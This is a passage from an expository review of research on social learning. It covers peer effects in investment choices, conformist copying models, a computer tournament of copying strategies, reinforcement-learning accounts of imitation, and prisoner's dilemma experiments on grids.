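
Outside the laboratory, someone who hears that a friend has bought an investment learns both that the friend thought it was worth buying and that the friend now owns it. Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, separated these two pieces of information with the help of a Brazilian brokerage. The brokerage created a new asset with a minimum investment of 2,000 reais, about half the median investor's monthly income, and telephoned 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives. A lottery decided whether each client who wanted the asset could buy it.

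In 78 pairs, the first client wanted to buy. The brokers then gave the second client one of three versions of the sales call, chosen at random.

| What the second client heard | Clients | Wanted to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the first client | 26 | 42% |
| The first client wanted the asset but lost the lottery | 24 | 71% |
| The first client wanted the asset and got it | 28 | 93% |

Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the first increase, of 29 percentage points, to learning. In a later survey, the brokerage asked clients to rate their own financial knowledge. Hearing that a friend or relative had wanted the asset raised demand by 58 percentage points among clients who rated their knowledge low and had no effect on the others. The groups were small, but one would expect this pattern if people were learning, since those who know less have more to learn.

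The second increase, of 22 points, is the effect of ownership. Both increases are only just significant at the 5% level, and the second comes from comparing 17 buyers out of 24 with 26 out of 28. The second increase may also include some learning. After the calls, 74% of those whose friend or relative got the asset said the news had improved their opinion of it, compared with 57% of those whose friend or relative lost the lottery, though that gap could be due to chance.

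Ownership also matters for reasons other than conformity. Of the clients who wanted to buy after hearing that the other person owned the asset, 60% said earning the same return was a significant factor and 44% mentioned being able to talk about the asset together. The Brazilian experiment had no group whose friends or relatives owned the asset without having chosen it. The Munich experiment had such peers in its Random treatment, and peers' holdings had a smaller effect than peers' choices.

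### Testing other explanations

The table shows how well each design deals with four other possible reasons for following people. For the Munich experiment, it covers the extra effect of a peer's choice, and for the Brazilian experiment, the extra effect of ownership.

| Possible reason | Franzen and Mader | Goeree and Yariv | Lahno and Serra-Garcia | Bursztyn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
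| Misunderstanding the task | Ruled out | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Guessing what the experimenter wants | Possible | Possible | Partly ruled out | Unlikely |
| Dislike of earning less than a peer | Ruled out | Unlikely | Measured separately | Probably part of the effect |
| Avoiding the effort of deciding | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The main doubt about Goeree and Yariv's experiment is that participants may have misunderstood it. Anyone who wrongly believed that the earlier participants had seen signals would have had a good reason to look at their choices. To check, Goeree and Yariv asked participants to explain their behaviour in writing, and a research assistant classified the answers from the low-stakes sessions by how confused they were. Misunderstanding cannot explain the errors in Bern, because almost nobody erred when the group answered correctly. In Munich,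 confused participants should have been equally common across treatments. In Brazil, 97% of the clients who heard about the other person's decision said they had believed it.

Asch's interviews show that some people yielded to please the experimenter. In Bern, 24 participants guessed that the study was about group pressure or conformity. Excluding them did not substantially change the results, but others may have guessed without saying so. The Coin treatment in Munich guards against part of this problem. Its participants were also asked what they would do in each of two cases, which might suggest that their answers should differ, yet they copied little. Participants could still have thought that the experimenter expected a peer's choice to matter more than a die. The Brazilian clients were answering an ordinary sales call from their own broker. The brokers earned money from sales under all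 three versions, so they had no reason to push harder in one of them.

Someone who dislikes earning less than others had no reason to give a wrong answer in the paid version of the line experiment, because if he trusted his eyes, he could expect to earn more than the others by contradicting them. In Goeree and Yariv's basic treatment, however, copying someone's choice guarantees the same result as theirs. Paying everyone according to the majority's choice removes that motive, and participants still looked at the uninformative choices about half the time. But they followed those choices only slightly more often than chance, which weakens this evidence of matching.

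Saving effort is a poor explanation for most of these results. Participants could judge the lines at a glance, and following a private signal is no harder than following another person's choice. The Munich participants had already solved the same problems alone and had a sheet for recording their answers, so repeating those answers was easiest. They also had to answer for both of the peer's possible lotteries, so copying did not spare them a decision. In Brazil, a client who wanted to avoid thinking could have relied on the other person's judgement whether or not that person won the lottery, so saving effort does not explain the effect of ownership.

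Concern for status, as in Bernheim's model, requires an audience. The line experiments had one, because participants answered aloud. In Munich the peer was anonymous and learned of the decision maker's choice only at the end, if at all. Only 11% of the Brazilian clients who heard about the other person's decision said they had worried that other clients would find out what they themselves chose. Franzen and Mader also describe an experiment by Crutchfield (1955) in which people answered anonymously. Among those who answered on their own, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who saw a group agree.

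## When people copy, whom they copy and how they combine it with experience

Most of the experiments so far isolate one reason for copying, but in ordinary life the reasons are mixed. A diner may know that the Bell is usually full, that a friend enjoyed the Anchor, and that her own last meal at the Anchor was poor. She needs a rule for when to copy and whom. Biologists and psychologists call such a rule a social learning strategy. The biologist Kevin Laland wrote about these strategies in 2004, and *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports that researchers have documented at least 26 since the 1980s.

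According to *The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning*, the most studied rules for copying depend on how many people do something, how well it worked for them, how confident they are, or how much prestige they have. These rules are about whom to copy. A well-established rule about when to copy is to do so when uncertain.

### Conformist copying

In this field, conformist copying means adopting the majority's action with a probability greater than the majority's share, whether or not the copier wishes to fit in. If 70% of diners go to the Bell, a newcomer who copies a random diner will go there 70% of the time, and her copying is unbiased. If she goes there 80% of the time, it is conformist. At 65% she would still side with the majority more often than not, but her copying would not be conformist.

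A simple way to copy like this is to look at three people chosen at random and do what most of them do. McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, give the resulting probability. If *p* is the share of people who go to the Bell, the newcomer goes there with probability

*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

For *p* = 0.7 this is 78%. If everyone copies this way, the Bell's share goes from 70% to 78%, 88%, 96% and over 99% in four rounds. If the Bell had started with 30%, its share would have fallen to under 1% in the same time. Under unbiased copying, its share stays at 70% on average. This effect is why conformist copying matters to students of culture. According to *Conformists and Mavericks*, it is the only kind of response to how many people make each choice that leads everyone in a group to behave alike.

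Researchers who fit models to data usually prefer a formula with an adjustable exponent. If a person has seen *n*ᴀ people choose the Anchor and *n*ʙ choose the Bell, she copies the Bell's diners with probability

*n*ʙ^θ / (*n*ᴀ^θ + *n*ʙ^θ).

With θ = 1 the newcomer is an unbiased copier. When seven people out of ten are at the Bell, she chooses it 80% of the time if θ = 1.64, as in the example, and 93% of the time if θ = 3. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* calls values between 0 and 1 anticonformity, which is a little misleading because she still chooses the Bell 60% of the time with θ = 0.5. She prefers the minority only if θ is negative.

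In the experiment in *Conformists and Mavericks*, people chose repeatedly between two technologies with random payoffs, one of them better on average. Individual learners saw what they earned, while social learners saw only how many individual learners had chosen each technology. Some social learners behaved as the conformist model predicts. The rest, the mavericks, did not respond to the numbers. Conforming raised earnings dramatically because the majority can be right more often than a randomly chosen individual. If 70% of the individual learners have found the better technology, copying one of them at random succeeds 70% of the time, while siding with the majority always succeeds.

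People do not always copy the majority disproportionately like this. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) invited visitors at a zoo exhibit to answer questions on cards, by writing or drawing, for a chance of a small prize. They varied the mix of written and drawn cards already on display. Visitors' choices between writing and drawing followed that mix weakly or at most proportionally.

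Evidence from whole groups is harder to interpret. Researchers have often inferred conformist copying from an S-shaped curve, in which an action taken by more than half of the group attracts more than its share of newcomers. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* argues that this curve does not prove conformity, because some individuals may be more active than others, or people may copy a few elders or experts more than the rest. Private experience can also look like conformity. Suppose 70% of diners go to the Bell because it is the better of two restaurants. A newcomer who tries both and has an 80% chance of telling which is better will choose the Bell 80% of the time, more than its 70% share, without copying anyone.

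### Choosing a crop

McElreath and colleagues studied what people do when they can see both how many others chose an action and the payoffs those people received. They began with a simulation in which five strategies competed over 5,000 generations: learning alone, which carried a penalty; copying a random person; copying the majority of three people; copying the action with the higher average payoff among three people; and comparing payoffs first, then copying the majority only if payoffs were tied. Learning alone won when the environment changed very fast, and copying the majority won only when it hardly changed at all. In between, one of the two strategies that compared payoffs won.

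Conformists do badly when conditions change because the majority is still making the old choice. If 90% of farmers grow wheat when potatoes become the better crop, learners who each copy the majority among three farmers reduce the share growing potatoes from 10% to under 3%. Learners who compare harvests can still notice that the few potato growers are doing well.

In the experiment, 163 students in Davis, California, farmed for 60 seasons in anonymous groups of four to seven. Each season they planted wheat or potatoes. One crop yielded 13 units on average and the other 10. Every 15 seasons everyone moved to a new farm, where the better crop could be different. Participants could move the mouse over boxes on the screen to see what each neighbour had planted the previous season and what it had yielded. The neighbours were real people, and the computer recorded which boxes participants opened.

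Participants improved more between the first and second seasons on a farm than over the remaining thirteen, because comparing their harvest with that of one neighbour who had planted the other crop was nearly enough to identify the better crop. On half of the farms, luck had little effect on yields (a variance of ½), and a single harvest of the better crop beat a single harvest of the worse one 99.9% of the time. On the other farms, where the variance was 4, it did so 86% of the time.

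Most participants appear to have used a strategy like the combination in the simulation. McElreath and colleagues write the probability of planting wheat as

P(wheat) = (1 − γ)*E* + γ[(1 − *Y*)*H* + *YF*].

*E* is the probability that the person would plant wheat going by her own experience, and γ is the weight she gives to other people. *H* is 1 if wheat had the higher average yield among the harvests she looked at, and 0 if potatoes did. *F* is the conformist formula with the exponent. *Y* is the weight on numbers rather than yields, and it depends on the difference *d* between the two average yields:

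*Y* = 2 / (1 + exp[δ*d*²]).

If the yields are equal, *Y* is 1 and only the number of people who chose each option matters. With δ = 2, *Y* is 0.76 when the yields differ by half a unit, 0.24 when they differ by one, and less than 0.001 when they differ by two. People who follow this rule compare yields first and consider popularity only when the yields are close.

This rule suited the setting because yields were easy to see and luck affected them much less than the choice of crop did. Copying the top earner was a bad idea in the gambling experiments because the risks people took were harder to see and luck had a larger effect on earnings.

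### Copying less than would pay

Researchers who study culture have found the same reluctance to copy that economists found in cascade experiments. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several independent research groups found people copying less than would have maximised their payoffs.

Reluctance to copy varied widely among the 225 participants in a 100-question online quiz reported in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*. Sixty-eight participants never copied anyone, and 155, presumably including those 68, copied on fewer than ten questions. Only 19 copied on more than half, one of them on 96. In the conditions that offered cues of success or prestige, participants who copied more had higher scores. Because participants chose how much to copy, this association does not prove that copying raised scores, but it is also no evidence that the others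 were right to avoid copying.

People copy a great deal when conditions allow it. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* examined contests in which entrants could read and reuse each other's code. Every entry except the first in each contest contained at least one line from an earlier one, and only 3.8% of entries had at least half their lines new. Half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the leading entry at the time. Only 26% were that similar to entries submitted after the leader, so people were copying the best entry and not merely the latest. Unlike quiz participants, these entrants could copy the leader's work exactly, change a few lines and submit the result.

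### A tournament of strategies

Experiments can compare only the few strategies their designers think of. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) reports a computer tournament that gathered more by offering €10,000 for the best strategy, and it received 104 entries.

The simulated world had 100 possible behaviours, each with its own payoff. Most payoffs were low and a few were high, and from time to time a payoff changed. In each round, every agent made one of three moves:

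- *Innovate* revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the agent did not yet know.
- *Observe* showed the agent a behaviour that someone else was using, and its payoff, both possibly with errors.
- *Exploit* meant using a behaviour the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Agents died with probability 1/50 per round. Those with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring, which normally inherited the parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together.

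The winning entry, *discountmachine* by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by observing, and so did the runner-up. Most theorists had expected a mixture of innovating and observing to win. Across all entries, a strategy whose share of learning by observation was one standard deviation higher scored 0.42 standard deviations higher, other things equal. Spending more time learning, by either method, lowered the score because agents earned nothing while they learned. The good strategies learned in short bursts, mostly when payoffs had just dropped.

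The two top entries also trusted old information less. If an agent had learned *i* rounds ago that a behaviour paid *w*, these strategies put its expected payoff at

*w*(1 − *p*)^*i* + *w̄*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*],

where *p* is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any one round and *w̄* is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. The first term covers the chance that nothing has changed, and the second the chance that something has. With *p* = 0.1 and an average of 2, a payoff of 8 seen in the last round is worth 7.4, but one seen five rounds ago is worth only 5.5.

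Observing used up a turn, just as innovating did, and in the first stage 53% of observations taught the agent nothing new, usually because it already knew the behaviour. Copying still did well because agents that exploit use the best behaviour they know, so the behaviours on display had already been filtered. Payoffs followed an exponential distribution. If the average payoff is 1, an innovator can expect 1, while the better of two random behaviours has an expected payoff of 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3. Someone who copies an agent that knows five behaviours can therefore expect about 2.3 without having to try any of them or see the payoff. When Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from this filtering, copying performed poorly. When they reprogrammed *discountmachine* to innovate instead of observe, it came last among the ten finalists.

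Filtering works only if the demonstrators' results reflect how good the action is. In the tournament, a behaviour that gave one agent a high payoff would give the next agent the same payoff unless the payoff changed in between. Ranking gamblers by their winnings also filters them, but it selects for luck and risk-taking. The tournament could not test rules about whom to copy, because agents could not recognise each other.

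The higher a strategy placed in the tournament, the lower the average payoff in a population where everyone used it. Pure copiers depend on others to find new behaviours, or on copying mistakes that happen to produce good ones. When copying was free of errors, *discountmachine* still beat the other finalists, who did the innovating, but a population made up only of pure copiers could not keep its payoffs high.

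When everyone can see the results of everyone else's experiments, each person prefers to let others experiment, and the group explores too little. Economists call this a free-rider problem. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a 2026 review, reports mixed evidence on whether people behave this way, although several experiments found that participants explored less in groups.

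### Adding copying to learning from rewards

So far a person either copied or learned alone. Psychologists who want to know how people do both at once usually start from reinforcement learning, in which a person keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. After choosing an action *c* and receiving a reward *r*, she updates its learned value *Q*(*c*):

*Q*(*c*) ← *Q*(*c*) + α[*r* − *Q*(*c*)].

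The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between expectation and result that she closes. She then chooses by the softmax rule, which for two restaurants is

P(Bell) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(*Q*(Bell) − *Q*(Anchor))]).

This is the logit form used for noisy choice in the cascade experiments, with β in place of λ.

Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared three ways in which seeing someone else's choice might enter this process. It could give a momentary push towards the observed action that leaves the learned values alone. It could raise the action's learned value, just as a reward would:

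*Q*(*d*) ← *Q*(*d*) + α′[1 − *Q*(*d*)],

where *d* is the action the other person chose and α′ is a separate learning rate for copying. Or the observer could build up a picture of what the other person values and consult it when she chooses. Najar and colleagues call these decision biasing, value shaping and model-based imitation.

Suppose a good meal counts as 1 and a bad one as −1. A diner's learned value is 0.2 for the Anchor and 0 for the Bell, and β is 5, so she would choose the Bell 27% of the time. She then sees another diner walk into the Bell. The weight on copying is 0.3 in all three versions.

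A momentary push closes 30% of the gap between 27% and certainty, raising her chance of choosing the Bell to 49% for her next choice only. With value shaping, the Bell's value rises from 0 to 0.3 and overtakes the Anchor's, so she chooses it 62% of the time. In the third version, her estimate of how much the other diner values the Bell rises from 0 to 0.1, while her estimate for the Anchor stays at 0. By the softmax rule, someone with those values would choose the Bell 62% of the time. She gives that figure a weight of 0.3 and her own 27% a weight of 0.7, so her chance of choosing the Bell becomes 37%.

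| Probability that she chooses the Bell | Next choice | The choice after that | Next choice if she saw two diners in a row go there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary push | 49% | 27% | 49% |
| Lasting rise in learned value | 62% | 62% | 82% |
| Inference about the other diner's values | 37% | 37% | 40% |

The middle column leaves out what she learns from her own meal in between. Choosing different numbers would change the levels but not the patterns. The effect of a pure push doesn't last or accumulate, while the other two effects do both.

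She also keeps learning from her own rewards. Suppose that under value shaping she tries the Bell and has a bad meal, a reward of −1, and that her learning rate is 0.4. The Bell's value falls from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.4 × (−1 − 0.3) = −0.22. Without the other diner's example it would have fallen to −0.4, so the example still affects the Bell's value after the bad meal.

### Telling the three apart

In earlier experiments, participants saw one choice by another person and then made one choice themselves, so an effect could not last or build up. Najar and colleagues therefore varied the sequence. Participants sometimes saw up to seven choices in a row, and sometimes made several of their own before seeing the other player choose again. They chose between two symbols, one of which won a point more often, and never learned what the other player had won.

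In the first two experiments, with 24 and 44 participants, the other player was really a computer. The skilled version picked the better symbol 80% of the time and the unskilled version 20%. For a third experiment, Najar and colleagues reanalysed data from 302 people who had watched the recorded choices of real players.

Value shaping fitted best. Among people who watched the skilled player, it best described an estimated 90% of participants in the first experiment and nearly all of them in the second. In the third experiment the figure was 53%, compared with the 25% expected if the four models had done equally well. Real participants were about as likely to repeat the observed choice on their second turn as on their first. Participants simulated with the momentary push model were less likely to repeat it on the second turn, even in a version that let several observations add up. Inference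 about the other player's values could reproduce the lasting effect, though less closely.

Two features of the task limit this result. Participants had to select the symbol the other player had chosen before continuing, so they had in a sense made the choice themselves, which may have strengthened the effect. Each choice was also a single step, and in such a task a rise in an action's value produces the same behaviour as a lasting habit of choosing it. Najar and colleagues acknowledge that only longer sequences of decisions could distinguish the two.

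Watching another player had a modest effect on performance. In the second experiment, watching a skilled player raised the share of correct choices by 5 percentage points compared with learning alone, and watching an unskilled one lowered it by 4. Participants also learned faster from their own rewards than from the skilled player's choices, even though that player chose better than they did.

People who watched the unskilled player mostly ignored that player's choices. They never saw the other player's results, so they must have judged skill in some other way. Najar and colleagues propose that they judged it by agreement, copying a little more each time the other player chose the symbol they already preferred and a little less each time the player didn't. Adding this rule to the model improved its fit in both experiments. The rule works well for participants who are mostly right, but those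 who start with the wrong preference will distrust the people who could correct it.

Ignoring the unskilled player also wasted information. With two symbols, someone who is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 80% of the time, because one can choose the other symbol. Some participants may have done this, since value shaping became the best model of the second experiment's unskilled group too when Najar and colleagues allowed the weight on copying to be negative.

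Agreement works only when the difference in skill is large. In the third experiment, one recorded player was right about 84% of the time and the other about 60%. Participants adjusted how much they copied only if they had been told the player's score on an intelligence test.

Other tasks encourage people to judge the person separately from the options. *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning* (Pärnamets and Olsson, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants tried to avoid electric shocks while seeing the face of a partner, whose gaze either pointed to the harmful option or was random. The same partners returned with new options. In the best model, participants learned separately how reliable each partner was and how safe each option was, and combined the two.

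### Learning whom to copy

All these models assume that people use a particular kind of social information, such as a single person's choice. Schultner and colleagues argue that people learn from rewards which strategies to use for social information, just as they learn which actions are good.

In their model, a person values an action by its features. These might include the restaurant itself and the share of diners who eat there. Each feature has a weight, and the value of the action is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. After a reward *r*, each weight changes in proportion to the surprise and to how strongly the feature was present:

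*w* ← *w* + α(*r* − *Q*)*x*.

Suppose a diner starts with all weights at zero and α = 0.2. She eats at a restaurant that 80% of people choose and enjoys it, which counts as 1. The restaurant's own weight rises to 0.2 and the weight on popularity rises to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In an unfamiliar town, the restaurant's own weight is no use to her, but she will choose a busy place because of the weight on popularity. If popular restaurants keep disappointing her, that weight can become negative, and she will look for quiet ones.

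Schultner and colleagues tested this in six online experiments with 1,941 participants. In the first, 285 people made 50 choices between two coloured squares, one of which gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. They also saw how many of 100 supposed earlier participants had picked each square. The crowd favoured the better square for half of the participants and the worse one for the rest. Everyone then chose between two new colours that gave rewards equally often. On the first of these choices, 92% of those who had seen a helpful crowd followed the majority, compared with 30% of those who had seen a misleading one.

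Fewer people went against the misleading crowd than followed the helpful one. If experience alone had determined the choice, the two numbers should have been about equal. Participants seem to have arrived with some tendency to follow majorities, and the version of the model that allows for this tendency generally fitted best.

The second experiment found the same pattern when people saw others' average payoffs instead of their choices. In the third, either others' choices or their payoffs were a good guide, and when the two conflicted, participants followed whichever had been reliable. With four options instead of two, 73% of those used to a helpful crowd chose the most popular new option, compared with 14% of the others. The effect carried over to an advice task after the colour game. Participants estimated the number of items on a screen, and the median participant moved 36% of the way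 towards another person's estimate after experiencing a helpful crowd and 27% after a misleading one.

The last experiment tested whether people learn about colours and crowds by one process. If they do, they should credit a success partly to a helpful crowd and therefore less to the colour. Participants chose correctly as often with a crowd as without one. But when they later chose between two equally good colours without a crowd, they preferred the one they had discovered alone, because copying had left them less sure of the other colour's value.

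The model predicted choices better than fixed strategies or value shaping did. Its advantage over value shaping does not overturn what Najar and colleagues found, because their participants had no strong reason to carry a lesson about copying from one set of options to another, whereas these experiments focused almost entirely on that kind of learning. The agreement rule that Najar and colleagues propose starts the weight on copying from zero for each new pair of options, so it cannot explain why people followed the crowd on the first choice between new colours.

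The crowds were computer-generated, and real crowds are rarely so consistently right or wrong. Participants also earned an average bonus of only £0.25 on top of £2. The experiments show that people can learn a copying strategy within minutes, but they don't show that people acquired their everyday strategies this way.

Schultner and colleagues simulated agents that began with no social learning strategies and learned from rewards how much weight to give different kinds of social information. In environments that changed often, the agents came to rely less on what others chose and more on the rewards others had just received, which is consistent with McElreath and colleagues' evolutionary model. They copied others' choices more when a wrong choice could kill them, and they relied less on every kind of social information when an action's reward fell as more people took it. Individual experience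 can thus produce, within a lifetime, much the same strategies that older theories attributed to natural selection.

### Hard tasks and large groups

If people copy more when they are unsure, a hard problem may lead a whole group to copy just when its members have least to learn from one another. In *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive crowds*, Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) tested this in an online experiment with 699 people, varying task difficulty and group size. Participants conformed more when the task was hard and copied more in larger groups, so Toyokawa and colleagues concluded that large groups facing uncertainty were likely to herd. Small groups copied less, and on easier tasks the copied choices were more often right. In those conditions, the researchers found that groups benefited from collective wisdom.

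A standard model in this literature shows how the same rule can have both effects. Each person chooses the Bell with probability

P(Bell) = (1 − σ)*E* + σ*F*,

where *E* is the probability based on her own experience, *F* is the conformist formula with exponent θ, and σ is the weight on others. Suppose that the Anchor is better, that experience alone would lead 60% of people there, and that θ = 3. To keep the example simple, let experience stay the same from round to round.

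With moderate copying (σ = 0.3), a large group ends up with 70% at the Anchor, the better option, which is 10 percentage points more than if people chose alone. This happens even if 70% begin at the Bell, because private experience gradually draws them away. With heavier copying (σ = 0.7), the outcome depends on where the group starts. If 70% begin at the Anchor, the share there rises to 88%, but if 70% begin at the Bell, 81% end up at the Bell and stay there.

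### People with different tastes

The behaviour that suits a majority can also be wrong for the person watching them. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, point out that conformity helps a learner when the same behaviour is best for her and the people she watches. Otherwise, the behaviour that suits her is likely to be rare among them. In their evolutionary model, strategies that depend on how similar others appear to the learner can evolve under certain conditions.

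Suppose a visitor is choosing between two restaurants. There is a 0.8 probability that most locals choose the one that suits local tastes, and the visitor shares those tastes with probability *s*. If she doesn't share them, the other restaurant is better for her. Overall, the majority's choice is right for her with probability 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*). This is 74% if *s* is 0.9. If *s* is 0.5, it is 50%, so she learns nothing from the majority's choice. If *s* is 0.2, it is 32%, and she should choose the minority's restaurant.

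*What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* extends this reasoning. Its participants received signals about whether earlier players had faced the same game, and some of the signals were reliably wrong. If a signal that is always wrong indicates that the games are the same, they actually differ, and the best response is to copy the minority. If it indicates that the games differ, they are actually the same, and the best response is to copy the majority.

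### Differences between individuals

Almost every experiment in this section found that people differ in how they copy. Some follow majorities, others look at payoffs, and others ignore everyone. Averages can hide these differences. If half of a group always follows the majority and the other half tosses a coin, group members follow the majority 75% of the time on average, but no individual follows it at that rate.

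Schultner and colleagues suggest that people who learn in exactly the same way come to differ in how much they copy because they had different luck, whereas the older view is that people carry different fixed strategies. A diner whose first few visits to crowded restaurants went well will rely on crowds more than one whose visits went badly. In their simulations, agents with the same learning rule in the same environment ended up giving widely different weights to others' choices, especially when the environment was changeable. In the experiment with the estimation task, the weight each person placed on the crowd by the end of the colour game helped predict how far that person later moved towards someone else's estimate.

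That link held across two tasks in one session. Researchers would have to test the same people again months later to show that such differences are stable. They would also have to follow children's everyday experience of copying, as Schultner and colleagues suggest, to show that luck causes the differences. Limits on mental capacity may also matter. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, a 2026 simulation study, finds that such limits shift the balance between copying a random person, someone in the majority and the most successful person.

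## Imitation and cooperation between neighbours

In Cournot markets, firms that copy their most successful rival drive each other's profits towards zero. When people interact only with their neighbours, however, the same rule can in theory sustain cooperation. Many models of human cooperation rely on this result, so it matters whether people copy their neighbours in this way.

### The prisoner's dilemma

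In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) used a version of the game with real participants, and the table shows one player's earnings in that version, in cents.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 30 | 0 |
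| Player defects | 40 | 10 |

Defecting earns a player 10 cents more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so it is always the best response, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But each player would earn 30 cents instead of 10 if both cooperated. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if a player's payoff is highest for defecting against a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector.

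Copying higher earners lowers average earnings if people meet at random. Suppose half of a large population cooperates. Cooperators earn 15 cents on average and defectors 25, so people who copy higher earners switch to defection. Once everyone defects, they all earn 10 cents.

### How clusters survive on a grid

Martin Nowak and Robert May changed this conclusion in *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992) by giving simulated players fixed positions on a square grid. Each player used one action against all eight surrounding players. It then copied whoever had earned the most among those neighbours and itself, which is the imitate-the-best rule with neighbours as the reference group. Cooperation could survive even when the payoffs strongly favoured defection, because cooperators formed clusters and mostly played each other.

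*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment modelled on this simulation, with payoffs that illustrate how this works. Two cooperators earn 7 cents each, a defector earns 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone who meets a defector earns nothing. Suppose a large block of cooperators meets a large block of defectors along a straight border.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Earnings |
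|---|---|---|
| Cooperator away from the border | 8 | 56 |
| Cooperator on the border | 5 | 35 |
| Defector on the border | 3 | 30 |
| Defector away from the border | 0 | 0 |

The defector on the border earns 30 cents by exploiting three cooperators, but each of them earns 35 cents from five cooperating neighbours, so he copies them. The cooperators on the border see people behind them earning 56 cents and keep cooperating. The border therefore moves one row into the defectors' territory every round. If defecting against a cooperator paid 12 cents instead of 10, the defector on the border would earn 36 cents and keep defecting. The border would then stop moving, but the cooperators would survive.

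A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears. Four cooperators in a square earn 21 each, while the defectors around them earn at most 20, so the square grows. A lone defector among cooperators earns 80, and all eight neighbours copy him. The nine defectors then have fewer cooperators to exploit, and defection spreads no further. According to EvoLudo, a website about evolutionary games, clusters of cooperators can expand along straight borders but are vulnerable at corners and ragged edges.

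### A grid of 169 people

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues put 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 grid whose opposite edges were joined, so everyone had eight neighbours. After each round, participants saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. They played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 in which the computer moved everyone to a new place each round, then 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours.

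More than half of the participants cooperated at first, but cooperation fell for about 25 rounds. At the start of the last part only 32% cooperated, and the figure fell again. When neighbours changed every round, cooperation stayed around 20%, about the level it eventually reached with fixed neighbours, so the grid had done little to sustain it. In contrast, simulated players who imitated the best on a grid of this size ended up with either no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, depending on how they started.

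Yet more than 70% of participants' actions matched that of the best earner in their neighbourhood. With only two actions, someone who ignores everyone else can match the best earner most of the time. Suppose a participant defects in 75% of rounds and the best earner in her neighbourhood defects in 90%. If their choices are independent, she matches the best earner 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time.

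To measure this effect, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues kept each participant's sequence of actions but moved the participants to random positions on the grid, and repeated this a thousand times. People in these artificial neighbourhoods could not have copied each other, but they appeared to imitate about as often as people in the real ones, with no statistically significant difference. No one said in the questionnaire afterwards that they had copied their best-paid neighbour, though the shuffling test cannot rule out that some people did.

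### How often people switch for no visible reason

Traulsen and colleagues had 400 biology students play 25 rounds in groups of 16. Each group was arranged on a 4 × 4 grid, and each person had four neighbours. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and ten had new neighbours every round. About 70% of participants cooperated at first in both conditions. Cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the conditions.

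In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62% of choices fitted "imitate the best" at the start, and the share rose later. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* to test the fit against chance. Over the whole game, about 75% of choices fitted the rule. This was almost exactly the share of defections, because the top earner was nearly always a defector. The fit was still slightly better than in 10,000 reshuffled versions of the data, and this time the difference was significant. There seems to have been some imitation, but much less than the 75% suggests.

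Traulsen and colleagues also fitted the Fermi rule, comparing each participant with the best-paid neighbour who had chosen the other action. With payoffs in euros, β was 1.20. At this value, a participant would switch 50% of the time when their earnings were equal, 62% of the time when the participant was 40 cents behind and 77% when one euro behind. Separate estimates for each action fitted better. At equal earnings, cooperators switched 53% of the time and defectors 31%, so payoff differences alone do not explain who switched.

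Participants often changed their action even when all four neighbours had chosen the same one as they had, so they could not have been copying a neighbour. Cooperators did so 28% of the time and defectors 25%, far more often than most models assume. If a cooperator and four cooperating neighbours each had a 28% chance of switching, all five would still be cooperating in the next round only 19% of the time. Clusters could hardly last at that rate, and none of the groups formed a stable one.

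When Grujić, Röhl and colleagues simulated three update rules fitted to these data, a fixed grid made no difference to cooperation under any of them, even with many more players. The grid increased cooperation only when they removed the random switching and left pure imitation. *Does human imitate successful behaviors immediately?* reports another set of experiments, in which people switched to a more successful action about as often as they switched to the same action spontaneously, so imitation again explains little of the switching.

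Some of this switching may have been deliberate. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators can earn €1.60 instead of €1.20 by defecting, and a defector may cooperate for a round hoping that others will follow. The researchers could see that these people had nobody to copy, but they could not observe why they switched.

### Responding to cooperation instead of payoffs

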